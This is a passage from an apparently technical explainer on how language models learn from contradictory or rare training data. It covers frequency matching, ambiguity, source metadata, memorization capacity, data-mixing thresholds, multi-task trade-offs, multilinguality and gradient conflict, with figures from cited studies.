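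Correct solutions had no advantage over coherent errors at any size. The table compares solutions of equal length because shorter ones tend to get more probability, and the coherent errors were slightly shorter on average. Krestnikov found the same with Wikipedia paragraphs after replacing names by one fixed rule, which changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". The models gave the original paragraph the higher probability per token in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

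When the false rule was more common than the correct one, the models usually rated the false rule's solutions higher. When 60% of the texts used the false rule, the smallest model rated the wrong solution higher on 72% of problems, and at 80% it did so on 90%. These are percentages of problems, not the probabilities that the model gave to wrong answers. A model whose probabilities exactly matched the rules' frequencies would rate the more common solution higher on every problem.

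Random errors had a different effect when they outnumbered correct solutions. The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a higher probability than its frequency in the training text. With two random errors for each correct solution, frequency matching would give the correct one 33.3%, but the model gave it 44.9%. With four errors, the model's probability fell to 36.1%, compared with 20% under frequency matching.

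### Why pairwise tests exaggerate the preference

Experiments on contradictory data usually compare the correct answer with one wrong answer and count how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. Suppose half the texts about a problem are wrong, and the model can't predict which of ten possible errors will appear. It gives 50% probability to the correct answer and 5% to each error. The correct answer is ten times as likely as any single error, so it has the higher probability in every comparison, even though the model gives half its probability to errors.

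At 86 million parameters, the correct solution won 87.4% of the pairwise comparisons in Krestnikov's main corpus. Its share was 77.6% against the one wrong solution that appeared in training, and 59.0% against all possible wrong solutions. The first two figures are three to four times as far above 50% as the third, so comparing the correct solution with a single error exaggerates the preference for it.

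Another experiment isolated this effect by varying the number of false rules and choosing each problem's rule at random. With one false rule, the correct solution won 47.0% of pairwise comparisons and had 47.9% of the probability. With two, it won 79.1% of comparisons, but its share of the probability was almost unchanged at 47.8%. With ten, it won 90.1% and its share was 38.7%.

Krestnikov originally interpreted the jump in pairwise results as evidence for a compression mechanism. Minimizing log loss is equivalent to finding the shortest code for the training text. A correct rule takes little space to store, whereas random errors have to be stored one by one, so training might favour correct answers. On this theory, a false rule should lose more probability the more space it takes to store.

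To test this, Krestnikov used a false rule that takes an offset from a fixed table and adds it to a product. At 86 million parameters, enlarging the table from 1 entry to 64 raised the correct answer's share against the single error in the corpus from 55.6% to 71.8%, but its share against all the errors the table could produce fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Models that hadn't learned the table spread their probability over its entries, which made each error look weak. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference grows with the length of the false rule. Despite its title, the paper now presents compression as a motivation for the experiments, not a finding.

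The same experiment produced an exception to the result for coherent errors. A table with one entry is a single consistent false rule, yet correct answers still had a 55.6% share. This rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

### When a cue predicts the error

Random and coherent errors differ in how well a model can predict them from the problem. Krestnikov varied this predictability in larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Each problem had about 17 or 18 possible wrong answers, and the score always covered all of them. Krestnikov used a different method in each corpus to choose which wrong answer to print. In one corpus the choice was random. In others it depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, or on the last digits of two or three numbers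 added together. In another it depended on the sum of all the numbers, a pattern that the models never learned.

| What determines the wrong answer | Correct answer's share, 474 million parameters |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 54.9% |
| Sum of all the numbers | 54.8% |
| Last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| Last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| Last digit of one number | 43.4% |

Correct answers had an advantage only when the models couldn't predict the error. This still held at 3.08 billion parameters, where the correct answer's share was 56.6% with random errors and 43.7% with the one-digit cue.

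A share below 50% doesn't prove that the models moved towards the false answers. Between the correct answer and the wrong answer that the cue selected, the correct one still had 65.1% of the probability at 474 million parameters. Much of the probability not given to the correct answer went to other wrong answers, which could mean that these models were less certain of the arithmetic. The corpora also contained different problems, so the models may not have learned the arithmetic equally well.

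The experiments support frequency matching as a good approximation for most errors that follow a consistent rule. Unpredictable errors got somewhat less than their share, for unclear reasons. The main results all come from mathematics and from models much smaller than commercial ones, and Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models.

### Why ambiguous distributions are harder to learn

A model may fail to match the frequencies in its training text even when matching them would give the lowest loss. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) studied how this difficulty grows with the number of possible next tokens. In their simplified setting, the vocabulary has d tokens, of which k are equally likely to follow a context and the rest never follow it. The model represents the context as an embedding, which is a list of h numbers. A final layer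 with h × d parameters turns the embedding into a score for each token, and the scores determine the probabilities.

The layer can store fewer contexts when each one has more possible tokens. To store a context, the layer has to raise the scores of its k possible tokens. Embeddings of different contexts overlap, so each of these changes also disturbs the scores for other contexts. As a result, the number of contexts the layer can store is roughly proportional to hd/k. In trained layers with 16,384 parameters, Zucchet and colleagues measured a somewhat slower decline. The number of contexts stored fell from about 1,030 with four possible tokens to about 385 with sixteen, a factor of 2.7 instead of the 4 expected from hd/k.

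The embedding must also contain at least 2k numbers to represent every possible set of k tokens exactly. With two numbers, the tokens' vectors can lie around a circle, and an embedding that points at one of them favours that token over all the others. But no direction favours two tokens on opposite sides of the circle over all the tokens between them. The minimum of 2k assumes that the rest of the network can produce ideal embeddings. If the embeddings are slightly off, the required size is larger but still roughly proportional to k.

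Fitting the distribution also takes longer, because each of the k tokens appears less often. Let t be the number of training steps times the learning rate (step size). The excess loss, or the amount above the lowest possible average loss, starts at about log(d/k), initially falls at a rate of 1/k, and is about k/t late in training. These formulas apply when the model is trained on the exact probabilities and k is much smaller than the vocabulary size.

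In ordinary training, the model sees only one next token at a time. Each step raises the score of the token that appeared and lowers the others, so the scores keep fluctuating around their best values. With a constant learning rate η, this leaves an average excess loss of

η · (k − 1) / (4k).

Zucchet and colleagues derived this noise floor for a single context with equally likely tokens, using an approximation that holds for small learning rates. They state it at η = 1 for simplicity.

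For k = 1 and k = 10, the formulas give these values:

| | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts a layer can store, relative to k = 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Smallest possible embedding | 2 numbers | 20 numbers |
| Initial rate at which the loss falls | 1 | 0.1 |
| Excess loss at t = 1,000, without sampling noise | about 0.001 | about 0.01 |
| Noise floor at η = 1 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Average number of draws needed to see every token | 1 | 29.3 |

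At a learning rate of 0.01, the noise floor for k = 10 would be only 0.00225. Practitioners often lower the learning rate during training, which should also shrink the noise floor.

Two conflicting versions of a fact correspond to k = 2, so a model needs only modest extra capacity to represent both. In theory, such a fact takes twice the storage of an undisputed one and needs an embedding of at least four numbers. OLMo-2 13B, an open language model with 13 billion parameters, has embeddings of 5,120 numbers. Sentences that could continue in dozens or hundreds of ways are more difficult to represent.

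To see whether complete language models have the same problem, Zucchet and colleagues trained a model with 4 million parameters on artificial text in which each word depended only on the previous two, with known probabilities taken from a collection of children's stories. Among contexts that appeared equally often, the model was less accurate when more words could follow. It consistently erred by giving some probability to words that never followed the context in the data. A model can therefore sometimes sample an answer that no source gave, even though log loss doesn't favour blends.

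Nobody knows the true probabilities for real text, so the researchers used the predictions of OLMo-2 13B as a substitute and measured how far the 1-billion-parameter version differed from them. The smaller model was again less accurate where more tokens were plausible. Among contexts of similar estimated frequency, the correlation between ambiguity and error, both on logarithmic scales, was as high as 0.61. This evidence is weaker than that from artificial text, because the larger model makes errors of its own and the frequency estimates are unreliable for rare contexts. Some rare contexts in real text are also easy to predict, for example when the model can copy a phrase from earlier in the same document.

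### Cues about the source

A model doesn't have to compromise between contradictory statements if the context shows which source the text comes from. Suppose one archive always gives the year of birth as 1912, another always gives 1921, and every document begins with the name of its archive. The model can then give each archive's year a probability of 100% in that archive's documents. With a 70/30 split between the archives, the average loss on the first digit that differs falls from 0.61 to zero. If a question doesn't mention an archive, the model still has to divide its probability between the two years.

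*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models judge the reliability of sources, points out that models usually train on documents without information about their origin. So they have to rely mainly on superficial features of style to tell sources apart.

Earlier statements in a document can also be a cue, because false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, found that two events mentioned in the same article were both marked as false about twice as often as chance would predict. They then trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on sequences of two statements. In a proportion ρ of the sequences both statements were true, and in the rest both contained random answers. A model that uses the first statement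 to infer which kind of sequence it is reading can lower its loss on the second answer. If there are very many possible answers, the loss falls by

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

This is 0.69 when half the sequences are true and 0.056 when 99% are, so the benefit is greatest when true and false text are equally common. The models learned the individual facts before they learned to separate true sequences from false ones. They were less confident in the correct answer to the second statement when the first was false. In this experiment, "true" means the usual answer for a subject, so a widely repeated error would count as true.

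Developers can also add source labels themselves. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes placing each document's web address before its text, which helps a model distinguish, for example, a meme about Apple's Tim Cook from a financial report that mentions him. The last 10% of training omits the addresses so the model also works without them, but adding a suitable address to a prompt can steer its answer. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that training loss fell faster with web addresses.

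Training with labels can hurt a model's performance when a prompt has no label. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments on artificial languages, that models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring the hidden source from a short prompt. With longer prompts, they inferred the source about as well and did better on downstream tasks.

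A cue can affect what a model learns from new text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023), researchers further trained a pre-trained model on statements marked with one of two meaningless tags. One tag marked statements that agreed with the rest of the data, and the other marked statements that contradicted it. When the researchers later added new statements, the model made more use of those with the reliable tag in its answers. The difference was small, and the model still partly learned the contradictory statements, which made its answers slightly worse.

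### Greedy decoding and minority answers

After training, a program turns the model's probabilities into text. If it uses sampling, a year with a probability of 30% appears in about 30% of responses. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so in the 70/30 example it produces 1912 every time, as it would if the split were 51/49. A user who sees only greedy answers never sees 1921, even though the model gives it a probability of 30%.

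Greedy decoding can also hide how much probability a model gives to errors. If the correct answer has a probability of 40% and ten wrong answers have 6% each, greedy decoding always gives the correct answer, although the wrong ones total 60%. This may partly explain why Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of test problems with greedy decoding after training on random errors, but only 35.5% after training on coherent ones.

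Since greedy decoding chooses one token at a time, it doesn't always produce the most common complete answer. Suppose 40% of documents give the year as 1912, 35% as 1921 and 25% as 1923. After "19", the digit 2 has a probability of 60%, so greedy decoding chooses it and then completes the year as 1921.

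## How model size decides which examples are fitted

If two documents give different birth years after the same words, no model can fit both, however large it is. But most training examples have different inputs, and a large enough network can give each input its own output, so training on average loss involves no compromise between them. A smaller network has to fit some examples poorly, mostly those that are rare or take a lot of capacity to store.

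### When one solution fits every example

The argument that large networks need no compromise has two premises. The first is that some setting of the parameters, w°, gives every example its lowest possible loss at the same time. The second is that training reaches a minimum of the average loss.

Let mᵢ be the lowest loss the model can reach on example i when trained on it alone. At w°, the average loss is

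(1/n) · [m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ].

No loss can fall below its own mᵢ, so no setting has a lower average than w°, which makes w° a minimum of the average. Any other minimum has the same average, so if one of its losses were above its mᵢ, another would have to be below its own, which is impossible. Every minimum of the average therefore gives every example its lowest possible loss.

The proof also works for any weighted average with positive weights, so in this case an example's rarity does not make its fit worse. The trade-off curve is a single point. Hu and colleagues describe this case for a linear network whose prediction tasks share one hidden layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach the loss it would have if trained alone, and any choice of task weights leads to that solution.

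Ma, Bassily and Belkin (2017), in *The Power of Interpolation*, made the first premise a formal assumption because practitioners were already training networks to nearly zero loss. They used it to explain why training on small random batches is so fast. At w°, the gradient of each example is zero, not just the mean of the gradients, so a step on one example doesn't worsen the fit to another. For suitably bowl-shaped losses, they proved that constant-size steps bring the expected loss towards zero exponentially fast. In Bertsekas's example, where no setting suits every example, such steps would keep moving around the minimum instead of converging to it.

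Real training only gets close to a minimum, and a low average loss, unlike a perfect fit, doesn't guarantee that every example is fitted well. An average loss of 0.0001 over 50,000 examples adds up to 5. If all of that came from one example, the model would give the right answer for that example a probability of less than 1%.

### Networks that memorize random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a network can memorize random labels. The experiment used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. The photographs then contained no information about the labels, so a network could fit the labels only by memorizing them. A small version of the Inception image network, with 1.6 million parameters, still reached 100% accuracy on the training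 images. It scored 9.8% on new images, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, it scored 100% on the training images and between 86% and 89% on new ones.

A network with a single hidden layer fitted 99.3% of the random labels. A larger network fitted 95.2% on ImageNet, where about a million photographs each received one of 1,000 labels at random.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that, in principle, a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can give any chosen outputs to n different inputs of d numbers each. The network uses d parameters to project the inputs onto a line, which puts them in order. Each of its n hidden units switches on just before a different input in that order, and the unit's weight corrects the output for that input without changing the outputs for earlier ones. The n switching points and n weights are the other 2n parameters. The CIFAR-10 training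 set has 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, so fitting it this way would take 103,072 parameters.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle why networks that can memorize noise do well on new data when they are trained on real labels. Their average performance can hide poor results for small groups.

### Inputs that a network cannot tell apart

The random labels in this experiment were fixed, so each photograph kept the same label throughout training. If the researchers had drawn a new label each time a photograph was used, the first premise would have failed. No network of any size could have had an expected loss below log 10 (about 2.3), the loss from giving all ten classes equal probability.

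The premise can also fail when the inputs differ. The later layers of a network receive only the output of earlier layers, so if a hidden layer produces the same numbers for two inputs, the layers after it can't distinguish them. *Conflicting Bundles* (Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez, 2020) calls such inputs bundled, and calls the bundle conflicting if the inputs have different labels.

Suppose the last hidden layer produces the same output a for every example in a batch. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the final layer's weights is then

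(h − s) · aᵀ,

where h is the list of predicted probabilities and s is each label's share of the batch. The formula contains no information about which example had which label. The gradient is zero when h = s, so training leads to frequency matching, just as if all the inputs had been identical.

Peer and colleagues tested this on a tiny network that had to decide whether a number was below 0.5. From ordinary starting weights, it reached nearly 100% accuracy. From starting weights that bundled all the examples, it gave each class a probability of 0.5. When 66% of the examples belonged to one class, it gave that class a probability of 0.66 for every input. The network had enough capacity for the task with either set of starting weights, but when the examples were bundled, its hidden layer lost the information it needed to tell them apart.

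Computers store numbers with limited precision, so two hidden outputs can cause this problem without being exactly equal. Peer and colleagues count them as equal if the difference is too small to affect the weight updates. They trained 176 fully connected networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and found conflicting bundles in those that were too deep for their width. Adding layers also adds parameters, so a network with more parameters can be worse at keeping examples apart.

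### Stopping before every example is fitted

The second premise, that training reaches a minimum, is often false because developers deliberately stop before then. The networks that memorized random labels went through their training data many times, whereas most language model pretraining assumes a single pass over a large collection of web text (Min, 2026, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*). *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes four passes as a widely cited limit beyond which returns diminish, although the developers of Microsoft's Phi-4 reported gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic text.

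Min studied the effect of training a model repeatedly on the same text when no more is available. On one billion tokens, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had its lowest loss on new text after 20 passes, or 32 with training settings adapted to repetition. A model with 153 million parameters did best after 112 passes, or 240 with the adapted settings. After more passes, the training loss can keep falling while the loss on new text rises. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes this as a shift from generalizing to memorizing. Developers who want a useful model therefore stop training before it fits every example.

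Some of the remaining loss comes from unfinished training. But many examples in large pretraining runs would stay poorly fitted however long training continued, because the models are too small to memorize the text.

### How much a network can store

Since most long contexts occur only once, a model with enough capacity could memorize what follows each one. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small GPT-style models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. These sequences have no patterns to learn, and each contains 704 bits of information, or 11 bits per token. The amount a model has stored is the total information in the data minus the number of bits needed to encode the data using the model's predictions.

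Each model stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The largest model in the main comparison, with 6.86 million parameters, stored about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds on what the models can store, since training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

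Other experiments gave different figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits per parameter when models saw each synthetic fact 1,000 times, and 0.7 bits after the researchers compressed each parameter to four bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' method to another family of small transformers and found 0.78 bits per parameter. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), small trainable additions to a frozen language model stored at least 2 bits per added parameter. A network's capacity evidently depends on its architecture, data and training as well as its number of parameters.

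Even by the highest figures, a language model has far too little capacity to memorize its pretraining text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. If general patterns left just one bit per token unpredictable, memorizing the text would take about 500 times the model's capacity.

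A shortage of capacity can improve a model. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the loss on new text began to fall only once the training data exceeded the model's capacity. They suggest that a model that can't store each example separately has to share information between examples, and so learns patterns that also apply to new text.

### Biographies mixed with web text

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested what a model leaves out when it can't store everything, using biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, in wording that changed from one exposure to the next. The researchers mixed the biographies into FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages. The mixing ratio r is the biographies' share of the training data. The researchers measured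 recall by giving the model the start of a sentence about a person and checking whether greedy decoding completed it with exactly the right fact.

Recall didn't rise gradually with the mixing ratio. In these runs, each model trained on 32 billion tokens:

| Model | Number of biographies | Recall near zero | Recall above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 320,000 | r from 0.1 to 0.25 | Rises steadily once r exceeds 0.3 |
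| 410 million parameters | 1.28 million | r from 0.1 to 0.3 | 80% at r = 0.4 |

There was also a threshold in model size. With 320,000 biographies and a fixed mixing ratio, the smallest models recalled almost nothing, but recall quickly rose past 60% above a critical size. This critical size was larger when the biographies made up less of the data. Models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters also showed a threshold in the mixing ratio.

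Longer training did not enable the models to recall the biographies. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model at r = 0.2 for 512 billion tokens, 16 times as long. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but recall was still near zero. The 410-million-parameter model did no better when trained four times as long, with each biography appearing about 200 times.

The smaller model had room for many of the biographies, since it reached 40% recall when r was at least 0.3. The number of training steps needed for a given level of recall grew in proportion to 1/r as r fell from 0.8 to 0.4, and much faster below 0.4. At r = 0.25, reaching 40% recall took more than 2.9 times as many steps as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher ratios.

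The effect extends beyond facts. Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds when they trained models on web text mixed with worked examples of calculating the slope of a line through two points.

### When a fact is worth storing

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by treating a fully trained model as a store with a fixed number of bits, filled in whatever way makes the average loss lowest. Suppose a person's employer is one of 1,024 equally likely companies. Storing the answer takes 10 bits and reduces the loss from 10 bits to zero each time the fact comes up, so each bit of capacity reduces the loss by one bit per occurrence.

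Let p be the frequency of this fact within the biographies. Since the biographies are a fraction r of the data, each bit spent on the fact lowers the overall average loss by r · p. The same bit could instead go towards web text. If g(M) is the amount by which one more bit lowers the average loss on web text, for a model that already uses M bits on it, the overall saving is (1 − r) · g(M). The model with the lowest average loss stores the fact only if

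r · p > (1 − r) · g(M).

Each side is a share of the data times the reduction in loss per unit of capacity. Suppose one unit of capacity lowers the average loss by 0.001 on biographies and by 0.0005 on web text.

| Share of biographies | Overall saving if used for biographies | Overall saving if used for web text |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| 40% | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |

The capacity goes to the web text at 20% and to the biographies at 40%, with the switch at one third. The inequality doesn't depend on the amount of training, which fits the finding that 3,000 exposures per biography made almost no difference.

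The threshold is sharp because every biography is equally common, so they all become worth storing at about the same point. A model trained only on biographies has no threshold, because it has nothing else to learn and stores as many as it can. Larger models store rarer facts because g(M) falls as M grows. Once a model has learned the most useful patterns in web text, extra capacity reduces the loss there by less. To store all the biographies, a model that has just reached the threshold still needs extra capacity equal to the number of bits they contain.

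If the loss on web text falls with model size as M^(−α), the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should be proportional to

1 / M^(α + 1).

Gu and colleagues measured an α of 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. They then trained models on 10,000 biographies that appeared with different frequencies and found an exponent of 1.152. By this estimate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are roughly 14 times as rare. Similarly, in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families of published models, larger models could reliably answer questions about less popular topics, as judged by Wikipedia page views.

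The rule also implies that removing facts from the training data can help, because the remaining ones appear more often. At low mixing ratios, the 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none of the 1.28 million biographies. When Gu and colleagues kept a random half of them and left their total share of the data unchanged, recall rose to 37%. It was 40% when they kept 56% of the biographies, but almost zero when they kept 62.5%. With real Wikipedia biographies, adding very short versions that contained only the name, birth date and occupation increased the number of facts learned by up to 20 times.

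Real text contains facts that vary in frequency and difficulty, so Gu and colleagues expect recall of a whole collection to change less abruptly than in their experiments. The threshold applies to each fact separately.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, derived the same kind of ranking for a network that learns several regression tasks. Each task depends on a number of features, and representing a feature removes a certain amount of that task's loss. A network with N hidden units has the lowest average loss when it keeps the N features with the highest value of

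frequency of the task × loss removed by the feature.

Suppose task A makes up 90% of the data and task B 10%, and each task has one feature that removes a loss of 4 on that task and another that removes a loss of 1. Learning A's features therefore lowers the average loss by 3.6 and 0.9, while learning B's lowers it by 0.4 and 0.1. A network with two hidden units, each representing one feature, learns both of A's features. Its loss on B is 5, although it could have fitted B perfectly if trained on B alone. A third unit would represent B's larger feature and cut the loss on B to 1.

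In experiments with 32 such tasks, wider networks mainly improved on the rare ones, and training ten times longer didn't make up for a lack of width. Small networks learned a little about a rare task whenever they saw it, but updates for the common tasks soon erased what they had learned. Huang and colleagues then added new tasks to the pretraining text of language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks.

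A similar threshold appeared in larger models trained on ordinary text. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tracked how several models compared two entities over the course of training. The 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models never learned a correct method and kept relying on the entities' positions in the text. The 13-billion-parameter model learned a correct method after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after 400 billion.

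### Balance or taking sides

A network that can't fit two examples fully may fit both moderately well, or it may fit one and give up the other. The shape of the trade-off curve determines which of these has the lower average loss. Suppose two models can each reach three solutions:

| Solution | Losses in model 1 | Average | Losses in model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the first example | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
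| Balance | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fit the second example | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |

Training on the average loss picks the balanced solution in model 1 and either end in model 2. No weighting of the examples makes training pick the balanced solution in model 2. If the first example has weight λ and the second 1 − λ, the two ends have weighted losses of 1 − λ and λ. One of these is always 0.5 or less, so the balanced solution, at 0.6, never has the lowest loss. In model 1, it has the lowest loss for any λ between 0.3 and 0.7.

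On a graph with one loss on each axis, solutions with the same weighted sum of losses lie on a straight line. Minimizing the sum moves this line towards the origin until it only just touches the trade-off curve. If the curve bulges towards the origin, the line can touch it anywhere, depending on the weights, but if it bulges away, the line can touch only the ends. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) identifies this as a drawback of weighted sums, which can reach only the convex parts of a trade-off curve.

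The one-parameter model with targets 0 and 10 can have either kind of curve, depending on the loss. With squared error, the curve bends towards the origin, so the model settles in the middle. With absolute error, the curve is a straight line, so a small majority can move the best output all the way to the majority's target. If the loss were the square root of the distance, then with equal numbers of each target, an output of 5 would have an average loss of 2.24, while an output of 0 or 10 would have an average loss of 1.58. The model would therefore fit one target exactly, even without a majority.

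Limited capacity can also make compromise a poor way to reduce average loss. Suppose two skills each need all of a model's capacity, and a half-stored skill is almost useless. Splitting the capacity equally then gives a high loss on both skills, and the average loss is lowest when the model learns only one.

Hu and colleagues worked out when weighted sums fail in linear networks with too few hidden units for their tasks. With a single hidden unit, a weighted sum can reach the whole curve only if the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions can be reversed so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. Three tasks fail this test if the second is positively correlated with both the first and the third, but the first and third are negatively correlated with each other. If the ideal predictions are random, the chance of passing falls very quickly as the number of tasks grows.

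They checked the result on SARCOS, a dataset for predicting the forces in a robot arm, using three tasks that fail the test. They trained 100,000 networks, each to minimize a weighted sum of the three losses with different random weights. The solutions clustered near the corners and edges of the trade-off surface, where the network does well on only one or two tasks. Two methods that don't minimize a fixed weighted sum found more balanced solutions that none of the 100,000 networks had reached.

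One remedy is to keep the weighted sum but use two networks, picking one at random for each prediction. In model 2, choosing between the two end solutions with equal probability gives an expected loss of 0.5 on each example, lower than the balanced solution's 0.6. Each prediction still comes from a network that fits only one of the two examples.

The proofs cover only linear networks with either one hidden unit or one fewer hidden unit than there are tasks. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that, in some experiments on modern networks, carefully tuned weighted sums did as well as more elaborate methods. Nobody has shown how often the trade-off curves of large language models bend in a way that puts some trade-offs out of reach of any weighted sum.

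### Languages that share one model

Multilingual models are a second test of how size affects compromise. Training on one language can improve a model's performance on another, because languages share concepts and often words, but the model must also store each language's own vocabulary and grammar. Researchers have found that adding languages to a model of fixed size eventually makes it worse at each one, an effect they call the "curse of multilinguality."

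Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured this in a study with 774 training runs and models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They compared multilingual models with single-language models of the same size, giving each language an equal share of the data. The loss on each language rose with the number of languages, but it rose less in larger models. The results fit the formula

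L = L∞ + A · K^0.11 / N^α + B · K^(−0.04) / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Doubling the number of languages raises the second term, which reflects limited model size, by about 8%. It lowers the third, which reflects limited data, by about 3%, because text in one language helps with others.

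To cover four times as many languages without a higher loss on any of them, a developer would need 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text, which is 32% less text per language. The increase in parameters is modest because languages have much in common. In a separate comparison of language pairs, languages interfered less with each other when they shared a script.

*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) found hardly any curse of multilinguality in models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The researchers kept English at 40% of the training data and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When each of these languages had its natural share of the remaining text, the 3-billion-parameter model's loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When rare languages had a larger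 share, the loss rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707.

The two studies may disagree because they divided the data differently. Gu and colleagues derived a rule under which a language with a tiny share of the data gets little capacity, so adding hundreds of rare languages should barely affect English. But if all languages have equal shares, each new language gets as much weight as each existing one. Foroutan and colleagues offer another explanation for the slight rise, that text in rare languages tends to be of lower quality. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because giving rare languages more weight also adds more low-quality text.

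Limited capacity may not be the whole explanation, even in small models. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of a model's internal representation needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages, yet the models trained in the paper still got worse as languages were added. Training may not find the efficient solution. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that small models trained on English and Chinese learn the two languages partly separately, which uses up capacity the languages could have shared.

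Size also mattered when researchers trained existing models further on specific tasks. In *English is Not All You Need* (2026), adding languages generally helped or did no harm. The one clear exception was the smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on a task that required calling software functions. Its accuracy improved up to four or five languages and then fell slightly, while the 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameter models kept their gains.

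## Gradients that cancel during training

Examples can conflict during training even in a network large enough to fit them all, because every step changes parameters they share. A step that lowers the average loss can raise the loss on some examples, depending on how their gradients align with the average gradient.

### How one step affects each example

Let g be the gradient of the average loss, so that a training step changes the parameters by −αg. When the parameters change slightly, the loss on example j changes by approximately the inner product of its gradient with that change. The inner product of two lists of numbers is found by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Therefore

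change in fⱼ ≈ −α · (∇fⱼ · g).

The loss on example j falls if the inner product is positive and rises if it is negative. Since g is the average of the per-example gradients, this is the same as

change in fⱼ ≈ −(α/n) · [∇fⱼ · ∇f₁ + ∇fⱼ · ∇f₂ + … + ∇fⱼ · ∇fₙ].

One of these terms is the inner product of ∇fⱼ with itself, which is never negative, so each example's own gradient helps to lower its loss. The loss on example j rises when the other terms add up to a negative number larger in size than this term.

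Suppose two examples have gradients (3, 1) and (−2, 0.5). The average is (0.5, 0.75). Its inner product with the first gradient is 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.75 = 2.25, and with the second it is −2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = −0.625. After one gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1, the first loss falls by about 0.225, the second rises by about 0.063, and the average loss falls by about 0.081.

Decreasing only the second parameter would have lowered both losses, because both gradients are positive in that parameter. Some training methods alter conflicting gradients to find such steps. Plain gradient descent instead moves in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest, even if the loss on some examples rises.

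The rule is a first-order approximation. It ignores the curvature of the losses, so it can fail when steps are large.

### Conflict on the way and conflict at the minimum

At a minimum of the average loss, g must be zero, since otherwise a small enough step against it would lower the average. The per-example gradients therefore add up to zero at every minimum, whether or not the examples conflict. The gradients are +10 and −10 in the one-parameter model with targets 0 and 10, and both zero in the two-parameter model, which fits both targets.

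A zero sum alone is therefore no evidence of a compromise. But if the gradient for one example isn't zero where the average loss is lowest, the solution is a compromise on that example.

Conflict earlier in training is even weaker evidence because it may disappear as training continues, as it does in the two-parameter model. More training can't remove a conflict that remains at the minimum.

### Planes against a blue sky

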